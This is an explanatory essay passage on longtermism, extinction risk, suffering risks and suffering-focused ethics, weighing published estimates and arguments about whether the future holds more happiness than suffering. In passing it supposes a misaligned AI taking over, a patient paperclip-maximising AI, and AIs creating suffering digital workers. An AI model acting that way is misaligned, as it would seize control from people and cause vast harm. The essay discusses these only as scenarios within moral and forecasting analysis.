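At a risk of 20 per cent the answer is 4, and at 0.1 per cent it is 999. Thorstad applies this calculation to published estimates of how many people could live in the future. The bottom row of the table below gives the original estimates, which ignore the risk of extinction.

| Risk per century | Expected further centuries | Future lives if Earth holds a billion people | Future lives if humanity fills the Milky Way |
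|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 99 | 10^11 | 10^27 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10^12 | 10^28 |
| Ignored | 10^7 (Earth), 10^11 (Milky Way) | 10^16 | 10^36 |

The figures in the last column are generous because they assume the galaxy is fully settled from the start. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, a civilisation has about a two in ten billion chance of lasting even 10,000 years, and settling the galaxy would take longer than that.

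In the model, there is also a limit to what one generation can achieve by preventing extinction. If people removed all the risk in their own century but left later centuries as dangerous as before, the expected number of centuries would rise from (1 − r)/r to 1/r, a gain of one century whatever r is.

Thorstad's arithmetic on the value of preventing extinction also applies to suffering. If a civilisation produces S units of suffering and H units of happiness per century, and r is the background risk per century, the expected future totals are S(1 − r)/r and H(1 − r)/r. Background risk reduces both by the same proportion, so it cannot change which is larger, but it can change how future suffering compares with present suffering. If the risk is 20 per cent and each future century is as bad as the present one, the expected future suffering is only four centuries' worth, and helping farmed animals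 now might well do more good than trying to influence the future.

For suffering risks, r should include only events that leave no successors. The figures near 20 per cent are for existential risk, which is broader. The philosopher Toby Ord puts existential risk at 16.6 per cent for this century, and attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median of 19 per cent. Ord's highest priority is AI, but *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that an AI takeover would probably leave successors. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that a nuclear war might kill most people but probably not everybody. The relevant r is therefore lower than these figures, perhaps much lower.

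The same reply disputes the assumption that r is constant. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving for 10,000 years is less than one in 22,000. A constant rate suits asteroids, which threaten every century equally, but it suits superintelligence less well, because the danger may largely pass once people have survived its arrival. Superintelligence may also be impossible, in which case it poses no danger.

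Uncertainty about r also raises the expected number of future centuries. If r is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent, the expected number is the average of 4 and 999, or about 500. Nearly all of that comes from the lower value of r. Averaging the two values of r first gives about 10 per cent, and wrongly implies only nine more centuries.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* applies this reasoning to lasting safety. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a civilisation can reach a state with almost no risk of extinction, and a 10 per cent chance that, if it avoids one disaster, no other destroys it before it gets there. The combined chance is 1 per cent, and 1 per cent of the 10^16 lives in the Earth-only estimate is 10^14, or 25,000 times the figure for a constant risk of 20 per cent. If one in ten of these lasting civilisations were full of suffering,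 the bad ones would still contain 2,500 times as many lives as that figure.

Thorstad acknowledges that a permanent fall in risk would justify the large numbers, but sees good reasons to doubt that one is coming. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* also notes that the reply relies on a large assumption, that a technology dangerous enough to threaten everyone could also remove nearly every other danger if people use it well. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 per cent, the author called the figure a subjective judgement.

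These doubts are reasonable, but they would have to be extremely strong to restore Thorstad's small numbers. On the Earth-only estimate, the possibility of lasting safety would add less than the constant-risk model already allows only if its probability were below one in 2.5 million. Few people could justify being that sure lasting safety won't happen, given how poorly they understand the future.

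The developments that might bring lasting safety are largely the same ones that could lead to lock-in. A single dominant power could suppress dangerous weapons, and settlements around many stars would be too scattered for one disaster to destroy. Civilisations that escape Thorstad's objection are therefore especially likely to have fixed somebody's values in place. The argument works even if persistence is unlikely. A chance of perhaps 1 per cent that civilisation becomes both safe and fixed is enough, if a fair share of those futures are bad.

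### Cluelessness

Appealing to small probabilities does less to answer doubts about whether we can predict the effects of our actions, because large stakes give no reason to act if nobody knows whether an action makes a bad future more or less likely.

*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests two ways to influence lock-in. People could delay it, for instance with international limits on the computing power used to build AI, laws on digital minds that expire unless governments renew them, or a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. Or they could improve its outcome by spreading power over AI among several countries and companies, and by encouraging moral debate before anything becomes permanent. If lock-in is near, such efforts need to work for only a few decades, because the locked-in institutions would then preserve their effects.

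Even over a few decades, an action can have many unintended effects. In Thorstad's example, a driver might run over the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent, and the government might have been a bad one anyway. This case poses little problem, because the driver has no more reason to expect an accident with good effects than one with bad effects, so the two possibilities cancel out.

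Other cases are harder because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. If a campaign persuades people to care about digital minds, companies might avoid designs that involve pain, but those people would also be easier to blackmail with threats to torture such minds. Both effects could be enormous, and it is unclear how to weigh them, a problem philosophers call complex cluelessness.

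Even preventing extinction may make less difference than it seems, because another civilisation might replace ours. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out and most other mammals did not, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, it gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. It estimates that such replacements might cut the value of preventing extinction by about 75 per cent. Anyone who hoped that extinction would prevent suffering would have to discount that hope similarly, without knowing whether the replacements would be kinder than humans.

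Thorstad concludes from his paper that if well-known calculations left out at least three important factors, there are probably others that nobody has noticed.

### Unawareness

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) develops this worry into an argument that nobody can justify choosing one action over another by its total effect on the world. By *unawareness* he means that some possible consequences have never occurred to us, and that we can describe others only coarsely. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both futures with almost no suffering and futures full of it. Somebody trying to improve the whole future therefore cannot list the possible outcomes and their values, as a gambler can list the six results of a die roll and what each one pays.

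DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets the argument out in three premises:

1. To prefer action A to action B because of its consequences, we must have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason, and the two actions are incomparable.
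3. Our understanding of any action's effects across the whole universe is that coarse.

On this view, the expected value of an action is a range rather than a single number. Suppose one reasonable way of filling in the unknowns implies that the campaign for digital minds prevents 5 units of suffering overall, while another implies that it causes 3. Averaging the two would require a reason to weight them equally, which nobody has. The campaign isn't exactly as good as doing nothing either. If it were, preventing 1 further unit for certain would make it the better choice. But the range would then run from 6 units prevented to 2 caused, so it would still be unclear whether the campaign reduces suffering overall.

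Several critics reply that unknown effects should cancel out, because we do not know which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that each new discovery tells us something about what remains undiscovered, so we can no longer assume that the unknown effects cancel out. This answer would not apply to someone who had discovered nothing, but people who study the long-term future have already found several considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

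Another critic, Ngo, points out that everyday decisions also involve unforeseen consequences and rough models, yet nobody concludes that they are all arbitrary. DiGiovanni replies that we understand the mechanisms better in everyday matters and have a record of success. He would suspend judgement only when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. It is hard to say exactly when it does, and it might not when a short chain of causes leads to an early lock-in. But an early lock-in would probably involve superintelligence, which DiGiovanni thinks we understand too poorly to trust our intuitions about.

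The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, published further replies in 2026 as competition entries. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* observes that the premise allows people to reach the idealised verdict indirectly. A patient who cannot follow a medical study may still have good evidence about which drug an expert would choose. For the far future, however, there is no expert whose record anyone can check. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that cluelessness is a serious problem, but recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of estimating their effect on all welfare.

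*A case for ignoring unawareness* discusses a more pragmatic response, which is to assume that the argument is wrong, since we have nothing to lose if it is right. DiGiovanni disagrees, arguing that even if nobody can compare total consequences, people still have reasons to be honest and compassionate, and would lose something by neglecting those reasons for an unjustified project.

The predictability premise is therefore easier to meet if best guesses count, because careful people then need only do slightly better than chance at identifying actions that make bad lock-in less likely. Otherwise, an action must be better than the alternatives under every reasonable assumption about what we do not know, and hardly any action aimed at the far future could pass that test. DiGiovanni's case against relying on best guesses is the less secure part of his argument, and he says he is most confused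 about his first premise and this part of the second.

He also explains that if the argument fails, what people should do depends on where it fails. People who trust their best guesses should search hard for considerations like the risk of blackmail, because one of them could reverse the conclusion. Those who think it legitimate to ignore consequences they are clueless about should probably turn to nearer problems, such as the suffering of animals alive today. Others may prefer to save their resources until they understand more. But waiting also has unforeseen consequences, and the saved resources might become available only after lock-in.

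## Is the future likely to hold more happiness than suffering?

The usual case for preventing extinction assumes that a surviving civilisation would create more happiness than suffering. This assumption is partly factual, since it concerns how many minds will exist and how they will feel, and partly moral, since people disagree about how much happiness can make up for a given amount of suffering. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, separates the two parts by comparing the ratio of good to bad that a person expects with the exchange rate they accept. Someone who expects ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering should think the future good on balance if their exchange rate is three to one, but bad if it is a hundred to one.

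In the ratios below, extreme happiness and extreme suffering count as equally large unless otherwise stated, so a ratio above one means more happiness than suffering.

The simplest forecast assumes that the future will be like the present but larger. Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried this in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), imagining that today's civilisation spread through space with its animals. By their count, there are about 13 farmed fish and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every living person. They think human lives are good on average and the lives of factory-farmed animals are probably bad. They are very uncertain about the lives of wild animals, which they think could be bad. They also expect the number of animals per person to fall.

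In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, whether the future is good or bad depends on how much small animals count. The future is good if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second. No experiment can show which rule is right, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that changing their other assumptions could also reverse the answer.

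Even the forecast for humans is less certain than it looks. Most people report more good feelings than bad, and few kill themselves, but people may go on living out of fear, duty or instinct even when they suffer more than they enjoy. Greater wealth may not make people much happier. Anthis (2022) points out in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* that reported happiness in a long-running American survey has changed little since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic.

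### What future people will want

Optimists usually put more weight on what future people will want than on how things are now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare the preferences of whoever controls the future with those we would have after long and careful thought. They call the preferences parallel if future rulers want what we would want, such as for all sentient beings to flourish. The preferences are orthogonal if future rulers care about something we regard as neutral, such as covering planets with geometric patterns, and anti-parallel if they value exactly what we think bad.

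Of the vast number of possible goals, very few are the exact reverse of ours, so values that drift at random are much more likely to end up unrelated to ours than directly opposed to them. If future people instead reflect carefully on their values, they will do so with more time than we have, better knowledge of other creatures' experiences, and probably greater intelligence. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect them to come closer to the views we would reach ourselves. They think that most of what people want for others is good, though they accept that sadism, hatred and revenge exist.

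Goals unrelated to happiness or suffering can still do great harm, since a ruler who only wants to make patterns might use workers that suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer that intended effects may outweigh side-effects. Someone who sets out to create happiness can design minds solely for that purpose, and so produce far more happiness per unit of energy than the suffering a mining company produces by accident. The AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly argues that how good a world is depends mostly on how much effort people put into making it good, even if this is only a small part of their total effort.

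Suffering caused by industry could outweigh happiness even if a civilisation deliberately creates far more happiness than suffering. Suppose it spends 1 per cent of its energy on minds designed for the greatest possible happiness, 0.01 per cent on minds designed to suffer just as intensely, and nearly all the rest on industry. If industry causes a thousandth as much suffering per unit of energy as deliberate torment does, happiness exceeds suffering by about nine to one. If it causes a hundredth as much, the two are equal. If it causes a fiftieth as much, there is twice as much suffering as happiness.

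The argument therefore depends on how much suffering industry would cause, and the workers of a future economy do not exist yet. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure, but that this pressure would not apply to engineered minds. They add that makers with even slight concern for such workers might give them good lives, though this depends on painless workers being easy to design.

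Cooperation gives optimists another reason for hope. A civilisation that has avoided destroying itself and reached other stars has probably learned to settle disputes, and people who cooperate usually benefit. But the benefits go mainly to those with something to offer. Anthis distinguishes moral patients, beings whose lives can go well or badly, from agents who can protect their own interests. If nearly all future patients are also agents, they can leave a bad situation or bargain for a better one. A caged hen is a patient with almost no agency, and the same could be true of many digital minds.

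### The record on animals

Pessimists point out that technology has so far greatly increased the suffering people cause to animals. Human life has improved in many ways, with less disease, poverty and violence, but Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, think the suffering in animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to continue would probably not have foreseen the growth of factory farming. A similar forecast about digital minds could also fail, because people may find them even harder to sympathise with than chickens.

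Gottlieb shares Ben West's hope that meat grown from cells will replace factory farming. He adds that space colonisation might speed this up, since cows would be impractical in a space colony but settlers would still want beef. However, he says this would remove only one kind of suffering and would not show that the future is good overall.

It is unclear whether factory farming supports the optimists' claim about intentions. Farmers do not aim to cause suffering, which suggests that people rarely want it for its own sake. But societies know about the suffering and could stop it, so in a weaker sense they choose it. Anthis lists the same facts as possible support for both sides. They are stronger evidence against the idea that decent intentions are enough to prevent suffering.

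### Values that spread

Even if most people have good values at first, those values may not last. When groups compete for space, values that lead people to expand and multiply become common. A community that refuses to settle a galaxy until it can rule out suffering will probably end up with fewer planets than one that leaves at once. This process favours a desire for more life rather than cruelty, but it may weaken any caution about what that life will feel like.

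Christiano thinks selection could also help altruists. Anthis reports Christiano's argument that values directed at the long term will spread over time, because people who care about distant generations have reason to save and invest, while those who care only about themselves have less reason to plan beyond their own deaths. But patience can also serve goals that aren't altruistic. An AI with the goal of making paperclips may plan billions of years ahead, and a dictator who expects never to die may be both selfish and patient. Anthis says it is unclear how far the argument extends to other kinds of altruism.

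An early lock-in would largely stop this selection, preserving whatever kindness or indifference people had at the time.

### Whether people are too optimistic

Althaus and Gloor argue in their Center on Long-Term Risk essay that people who expect a very good future have probably not corrected enough for their own biases. Most people overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate the chance of bad ones, and they tend to believe what they would like to be true. Working towards a utopia is inspiring, and preventing extinction appeals to people's wish that they and their families survive, but thinking about vast suffering every day is miserable. People may therefore spend less time looking for ways the future could go wrong.

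Such biases are a good reason to lower a very confident forecast, but they do not show by how much. People can also be too pessimistic. Anthis notes that pessimism can become fashionable in some groups, although he thinks effective altruists are more likely to lean towards optimism. Suffering may also seem more common than it is because it is vivid.

### Many routes to disaster

A civilisation could cause vast suffering in many ways, including through indifference, competition, cruelty and threats. Each may be unlikely, but Althaus and Gloor argue that the chance of at least one happening could be fairly high. For example, if there were ten independent ways, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent.

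People tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several events will happen. Althaus and Gloor cite research by the psychologists Bar-Hillel and Neter, who found that people may even judge this to be less likely than a single event on the list, though it can't be. Somebody who dismisses ten disasters one by one as far-fetched may therefore be too confident that none of them will happen.

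However, the routes are unlikely to be independent. A civilisation that ignores the suffering of its digital workers will probably ignore the suffering of simulated people too. The table shows how much this matters. Each of the ten routes has an overall chance of 1 per cent in every row, and only the connection between them changes.

| How the ten routes are connected | Chance that at least one happens |
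|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 10% |
| They are independent | 9.6% |
| All require an indifferent civilisation, which has a 10% chance; each then has a 10% chance | 6.5% |
| All require an indifferent civilisation, which has a 2% chance; each then has a 50% chance | 2% |
| Either all happen or none does | 1% |

The more the routes depend on a common cause, the less likely it is that any of them happens. But when one does happen, others are more likely to happen too. The expected number of routes that occur is 0.1 in every row, because there are ten routes and each has a 1 per cent chance. If each route adds the same amount of suffering, the expected total is also the same in every row. Dependence therefore affects the probability of a disaster much more than the expected amount of suffering.

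The result is also only as reliable as the 1 per cent figures. If each independent route has a 0.1 per cent chance instead, the total is only about 1 per cent. Describing scenarios more finely does not raise the total. Splitting "an AI creates suffering workers" into mining robots and building robots makes two entries, but the original probability is divided between them.

The same arithmetic applies to happiness. Programs that learn from rewards might enjoy them, and an AI that needs motivated workers might find that pleasure motivates them better than pain. Ten independent routes to accidental happiness, each with a 1 per cent chance, would also give a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one occurring. Althaus and Gloor accept that many of the processes that could create suffering could also create unintended pleasure. An indifferent civilisation might therefore create a great deal of feeling,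 but we cannot tell from counting routes whether it would be mostly good or bad.

### Is suffering simpler than value?

Another reason Althaus and Gloor expect accidents to turn out badly is that they think there are probably fewer ways to arrange matter into something people would value highly than into something that suffers badly. On this view, a good life needs several things together, perhaps including love, knowledge, freedom and variety, while suffering can be terrible without any of them.

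The philosopher Thomas Hurka illustrates the difference with two worlds, one containing only intense, mindless pleasure and the other only intense physical pain. He thinks the first may be better than nothing but is surely not very good, while the second is vastly worse than nothing. Many people react similarly to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experiences they like. They would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things and know people, not just feel as if they did.

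If Hurka is right, accidental pleasure counts for less than accidental pain. If an indifferent AI happened to create equal amounts of both, someone who cares only about how experiences feel would say the good and the bad cancel out. Someone who thinks mindless pleasure is only a tenth as good as equally intense pain is bad would see ten units of bad for every unit of good. The two would disagree about the ratio of value to disvalue even though they agree on the ratio of happiness to suffering.

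If value is complex, deliberately creating it also takes more resources. A civilisation that wants only pleasure can make copies of one small, blissful mind. If it wants friendship and achievement, it may need whole societies, which could use much more energy for each unit of value. People who believe that value is complex therefore have less reason to expect the intended effects of future people's actions to outweigh the side-effects.

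Things that are hard to make by accident can still become common if people make them deliberately. Accidents produce rubble far more often than houses, yet most cities contain more houses than rubble because people build houses and clear rubble away. If good things are more complex than bad ones, a future without deliberate effort looks worse, but this is little evidence of how many people will make that effort. The claim that good things are more complex also depends on a particular view of value. If only pleasure and pain matter, pleasure may be no more complex than pain.

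Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how complexity could affect the future. They give each of several independent features of a future a random score between 0 and 1, then multiply the scores, so one very low score is enough to ruin a future that does well on everything else. With five features, the average future scores about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below about 0.034. Even a future that does better than 99.9 per cent of the others scores only about 0.48.

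The model measures how far a future falls short of the best possible one. Its scores never drop below zero, so it cannot show that suffering will exceed happiness. It does suggest that the good in an ordinary future might be easy to outweigh. If such a future achieves 3 per cent of the best possible value, an equal amount of suffering would cancel it out. A civilisation might look rich and successful to the people running it and still have that much suffering among beings they ignore.

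### Published estimates

The most optimistic estimate on record is a million units of happiness to one of suffering. Althaus and Gloor heard it in conversation from well-known effective altruists and think it is much too high. Such an extreme forecast would need an enormous amount of evidence, because even a small doubt reduces it sharply. If someone were 99 per cent sure of the million-to-one ratio and gave the remaining 1 per cent to an equally large future divided evenly between happiness and suffering, the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering would be about 200 to one.

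That is still a very good future by most people's standards. Althaus and Gloor think the ratio is greater than one, and plausibly quite a bit greater, even though they regard suffering risks as a neglected priority. They disagree with many optimists mainly about how much happiness it would take to outweigh the suffering.

Another supporter of giving priority to preventing suffering has published a guess that a near-ideal future in space is about 40 times less likely than futures in which space colonisation leads to much less happiness. If those are the only possibilities, a civilisation that settles space has about a 2.4 per cent chance of reaching a near-ideal future. The author's hunch was nearer 100 times, but the author lowered it to allow for other people's greater optimism. The author would raise the chance to perhaps 10 per cent if, for example, many countries banned factory farming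 for mostly moral reasons or the leading technological powers reached a major agreement on AI.

To reduce the influence of any single argument, Anthis lists six arguments that human expansion would be good, six that it would be bad and eleven that could favour either side, gives each a score, and adds the scores up in different ways. About 30 per cent of the totals are highly negative, 40 per cent weakly negative and 30 per cent weakly positive. Hardly any are highly positive. These percentages show how often different ways of adding up people's judgements give each answer, so they do not mean that there is a 70 per cent chance of a bad future. Several of the arguments overlap, so the totals depend on how well he avoids counting the same evidence twice.

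Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic. They conclude that space colonisation by humans or their descendants has positive expected value on most views that judge the future by welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority. They think its expected value is negative only on views that give fairly strong priority to avoiding bad things. This conclusion does not include their separate arguments about other colonisers or about rescuing beings elsewhere.

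Five people who wrote a critique of that conclusion in 2022 gave their own probabilities that reducing extinction risk is good on balance. They had agreed to argue the other side, but not all of them ended up pessimistic. One gave 85 per cent, another 50 per cent, and a third 55 per cent, assuming that happiness and suffering count equally. A fourth gave 30 per cent for an imaginary button that would reduce extinction risk and change nothing else, but 75 per cent for the work people actually do, largely because he thought alignment would also reduce suffering risks. The fifth gave 95 per cent for preventing extinction by AI and 75 per cent for preventing it by other causes. Many of the group had been new to the subject a month earlier, so the range of their answers is more informative than any average.

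An assumption about the future's quality can determine whether raising the chance of survival does good or harm. In a more recent illustration, Forethought assumes an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 per cent of the best possible one. Removing the 20 per cent risk would add 2 per cent of the best possible value, while making every surviving future ideal would add 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. If the surviving future were instead worth minus 10 per cent, removing the risk would lose 2 per cent. Making that future ideal would then add even more than 72 per cent, because it would start from a lower value.

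All of these numbers are judgements, and they cannot be averaged because they are estimates of different things: the ratio of happiness to suffering, the chance of a near-ideal future, and the probability that work to prevent extinction is good. At most, they show that people who have thought about the matter disagree widely, and that even some who give priority to suffering expect more happiness than suffering.

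### The median and the expected future

People can also disagree because some are forecasting the median future and others the expected value. The median future is the one in the middle when all possible futures are ranked from worst to best. The expected value is an average, so a few extreme futures can pull it far from the median.

Althaus and Gloor expect happiness to exceed suffering on average, but they are less confident that the median future is good, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it. Suppose there are 41 equally likely futures, one near-ideal and worth 100 units, and the other 40 slightly bad and worth −1 each. The median is −1, but the average is about +1.5. Someone who accepted these figures would expect things to go badly but would still have a reason to prevent extinction.

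If each ordinary future were worth −3, the average would fall to about −0.5. The break-even point is −2.5, so a moderate change in the value of ordinary futures is enough to reverse the conclusion.

Extremely bad futures matter at least as much. If one of the 40 ordinary futures were a hell worth −100, while the rest stayed at −1, the average would be about −1, though the median would not change. Optimists think such a hell is much less likely than a near-ideal future because few people would deliberately create one. Pessimists reply that one cruel ruler might be enough, and that a mostly peaceful record is weak evidence of safety if the worst disasters are rare and enormous.

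Experiences themselves may vary in the same lopsided way. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the range of possible feelings extends far beyond what human brains can support, a few minds at either extreme could outweigh a very large number of ordinary ones.

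## How do suffering-focused views weigh survival against extinction?

Gottlieb's comparison between the ratio of good to bad that a person expects and the exchange rate they accept can be written as a formula. Let H be the expected happiness if civilisation survives, S the expected suffering, and k the exchange rate. The value of survival is then:

V = H − kS

If extinction has a value of zero, survival is better only when V is above zero, which requires H/S to be greater than k. Published guesses about H/S vary enormously, so suppose for illustration that the ratio is 100 to 1.

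| Exchange rate (k) | V for 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | Survival |
| 10 | 90 | Survival |
| 1,000 | −900 | Extinction |

On a lexical view, no amount of happiness outweighs sufficiently intense suffering, so no number works for k. If the single unit of suffering includes anything that intense, extinction is better on this view, however large H is.

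Assuming a larger future doesn't settle the disagreement. If the future is a billion times as big, the figure in the first row becomes 99 billion and the figure in the last becomes −900 billion.

The ratio in the formula is expected happiness divided by expected suffering, not the average of the ratios in different futures. If two futures are equally likely, one with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering and the other with 1 of happiness and 10 of suffering, the average of their ratios is about 500. But expected happiness is 500.5 and expected suffering is 5.5, a ratio of only about 91. At an exchange rate of 100, V is therefore −49.5, although someone using the average of the ratios would conclude that survival is clearly better.

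Setting the value of extinction at zero is a simplification that leaves out the deaths of people alive now and any suffering that would continue without humans. It also assumes that extinction does not count as bad by definition. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, points out that if an existential catastrophe means the loss of much of the future's expected value, preventing one is good by definition. Whether extinction is such a catastrophe depends on what would have happened otherwise.

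Some philosophers would add another term to the formula because they think humanity's existence has value apart from anyone's welfare. Johann Frick compares humanity to a natural wonder or a great work of art. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against such views by comparing extinction with several futures. In the extinction he imagines, the last generation lives out its life peacefully and has no successors. This seems better than endless generations of misery, so humanity's extra value must have a limit.

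He then imagines a future in which every life is just barely not worth living, and improves the lives one at a time until all are barely worth living. Anyone who believes in the extra value has to say when survival becomes better than extinction. If this happens while the bad lives still outweigh the good ones, humanity's value is making up for people's bad lives. If it happens only later, the extra value seems arbitrarily restricted. Fanciullo concludes that only the balance of welfare matters. Some people may be willing to let humanity's value make up for slightly bad lives, but they then need to say how much it can make up for. The argument does not settle k, because two people who both judge by welfare can still weigh suffering differently.

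### The family of views

The modern debate began with Karl Popper, who wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) gave the idea its name. Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, and negative utilitarians give suffering more weight than happiness or count only suffering. Other suffering-focused views start from preferences, priority for the worst off, or the ethics of creating new people.

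| View | What it counts | Is a 100-to-1 future better than extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Happiness and suffering equally | Yes |
| Negative-leaning utilitarianism | Both, but suffering more heavily | Yes, if k is below 100 |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Only suffering | No |
| Lexical negative utilitarianism | Both, but no happiness outweighs any suffering | No |
| Lexical threshold view | Both, but no happiness outweighs suffering beyond a certain level | Only if no suffering passes that level |
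| Tranquilism | Only experiences that someone craves to change | No |
| Antifrustrationism | Only frustrated preferences | No, if it frustrates any |
| Prioritarianism | Everyone's welfare, with extra weight for the worst off | Depends on how much extra weight |
| Asymmetry about creating lives | New bad lives count against a future, but new good lives do not count in its favour | No, if any new lives are bad overall |

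According to tranquilism, an experience is bad to the extent that the person wants it to stop or change, and quiet contentment is as good as ecstasy. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) defends a closely related view, that positive wellbeing does not exist. He says he might call a spa visit pleasant, but would only mean that he felt less discomfort than usual. Even after major accomplishments, he has mainly felt relief. He thinks people who report feelings above neutral categorise their experiences differently, but he does not claim they are mistaken. He is also unsure what more anyone could say to settle the matter, so people who are confident they have felt joy have little reason to change their minds.

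Antifrustrationism, a view associated with the philosopher Christoph Fehige, judges outcomes by preferences instead of feelings. It holds that creating a desire and satisfying it is no better than never creating it, but creating a desire and frustrating it is worse. In *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, Fricke (2002) examined several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and found none satisfactory as a theory of benevolence. He thought two preference-based versions deserved further study, though neither differed fundamentally from classical utilitarianism.

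Under prioritarianism, the number of good lives needed to outweigh a bad one depends on the version of the view and on how good and bad the lives are. In one simple version, a life with welfare w has a moral value of 1 − e^(−w), where e is about 2.718. A life at +1 then adds 0.63 and a life at −1 subtracts 1.72, so it takes about 2.7 of these good lives to outweigh one bad life. At +5 and −5, it takes about 148. A formula with a gentler curve would give lower numbers, but any such formula gives the worst lives more weight than they would get from their welfare alone.

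The asymmetry about creating lives matches a common intuition that people have no duty to have a child who would be happy, but a strong duty not to have one who would live in agony. It is hard to turn this into a consistent ranking. If creating a person with a good life is exactly as good as creating nobody, and so is creating a person with a superb life, then the good life and the superb life must be equally good. One response is that creating a happy person and creating nobody are not equally good but impossible to compare precisely. The philosopher David Benatar instead argues that coming into existence can be bad for someone but never good, so on his view almost everyone's birth harmed them.

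### Why the units are contested

There is no natural unit for happiness or suffering, so it is unclear what it means to weigh suffering ten times as heavily as happiness. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Ord argues that this makes negative-leaning utilitarianism either incoherent or unattractive. He can think of only two ways to put happiness and suffering on one scale. If the scale measures how good or bad something is morally, a unit of each has equal moral weight by definition, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. If it measures how much something affects a person's wellbeing, the view will condemn some choices that are good for the person who makes them.

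Benthamite, who posts short videos on ethics, suggests a third way to define units of happiness and suffering. The happiest brain that could be built from a certain number of elementary particles provides one unit of happiness, and the brain that would suffer most, built from the same number, provides one unit of suffering. This scale suits the long-term future because a civilisation has only so much matter and energy to turn into minds. However, nobody has had either brain's experiences, so any exchange rate between them is a guess.

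People often say that the worst suffering they can imagine is much stronger than the best happiness. This asymmetry may be an accident of evolution, since an animal that could give itself bliss at will might stop eating and breeding. If so, engineered minds need not share it. But some people think that relieving agony is urgent in a way that creating happiness, however intense, can never be. If they are right, better technology will not bring k down to one.

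The choice of units does not affect whether survival is judged better than extinction, as long as the forecast and the exchange rate use the same units. If we halve the unit of happiness, a future with 100 units now has 200, and an exchange rate of 10 becomes 20. H/S and k both double, so the comparison stays the same. But it is a mistake to combine one person's forecast, made with ordinary pleasures and pains in mind, with another person's exchange rate, chosen with torture in mind.

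### Four futures

Four imaginary futures, all equally long, show how the exchange rate affects priorities.

- *Business as usual*: Life continues as it is today, with poverty, illness, factory farms and wild animals that mostly die young. All the suffering is on Earth.
- *Astronomical suffering*: Civilisation spreads through space and creates vast numbers of minds. Ninety per cent have lives of moderate suffering, ten per cent suffer strongly or unbearably, and there is little or no happiness.
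- *Small paradise*: Everyone on Earth is always happy, and nobody suffers.
- *Astronomical paradise*: The same paradise extends across as many galaxies as possible.

Suppose that business as usual and astronomical suffering each have a 10 per cent chance, and that business as usual contains one unit of suffering while astronomical suffering contains a billion. Turning every business-as-usual future into a small paradise would prevent an expected 0.1 units of suffering. Shifting one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual would prevent about 10 million units, or 100 million times as much. Anyone who wants to reduce suffering should therefore work on preventing the worst futures, even if the chance of success is small.

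If an astronomical paradise contains a billion units of happiness, classical utilitarians give it as much weight as a billion units of suffering. Moving one percentage point of probability from a small paradise to an astronomical one then adds about 10 million units of expected happiness. At an exchange rate of one unit of happiness per unit of suffering, this is as good as preventing 10 million units of suffering. At an exchange rate of 100, preventing the suffering is 100 times as valuable.

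Which change to work on also depends on how easy each is. Suppose the same effort could either raise the chance of astronomical paradise by one percentage point or lower the chance of astronomical suffering by a hundredth of a point. The two would be equally valuable on a view that treats preventing the suffering as 100 times as important as creating the paradise. Whether a view is downside-focused therefore depends partly on facts about the world. One supporter of suffering-focused ethics estimates that a view becomes downside-focused if it treats reducing extreme suffering as about 100, or maybe 1,000, times as important as creating optimised happiness. At lower ratios, whether it is downside-focused depends on other details of the view. The range is a personal judgement about what people can realistically change.

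A downside-focused person need not prefer extinction. Someone who expects the future to contain 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, and who thinks 50 units of happiness are enough to outweigh one of suffering, should want civilisation to survive. They might still do more good by making the worst futures less likely than by reducing the risk of extinction.

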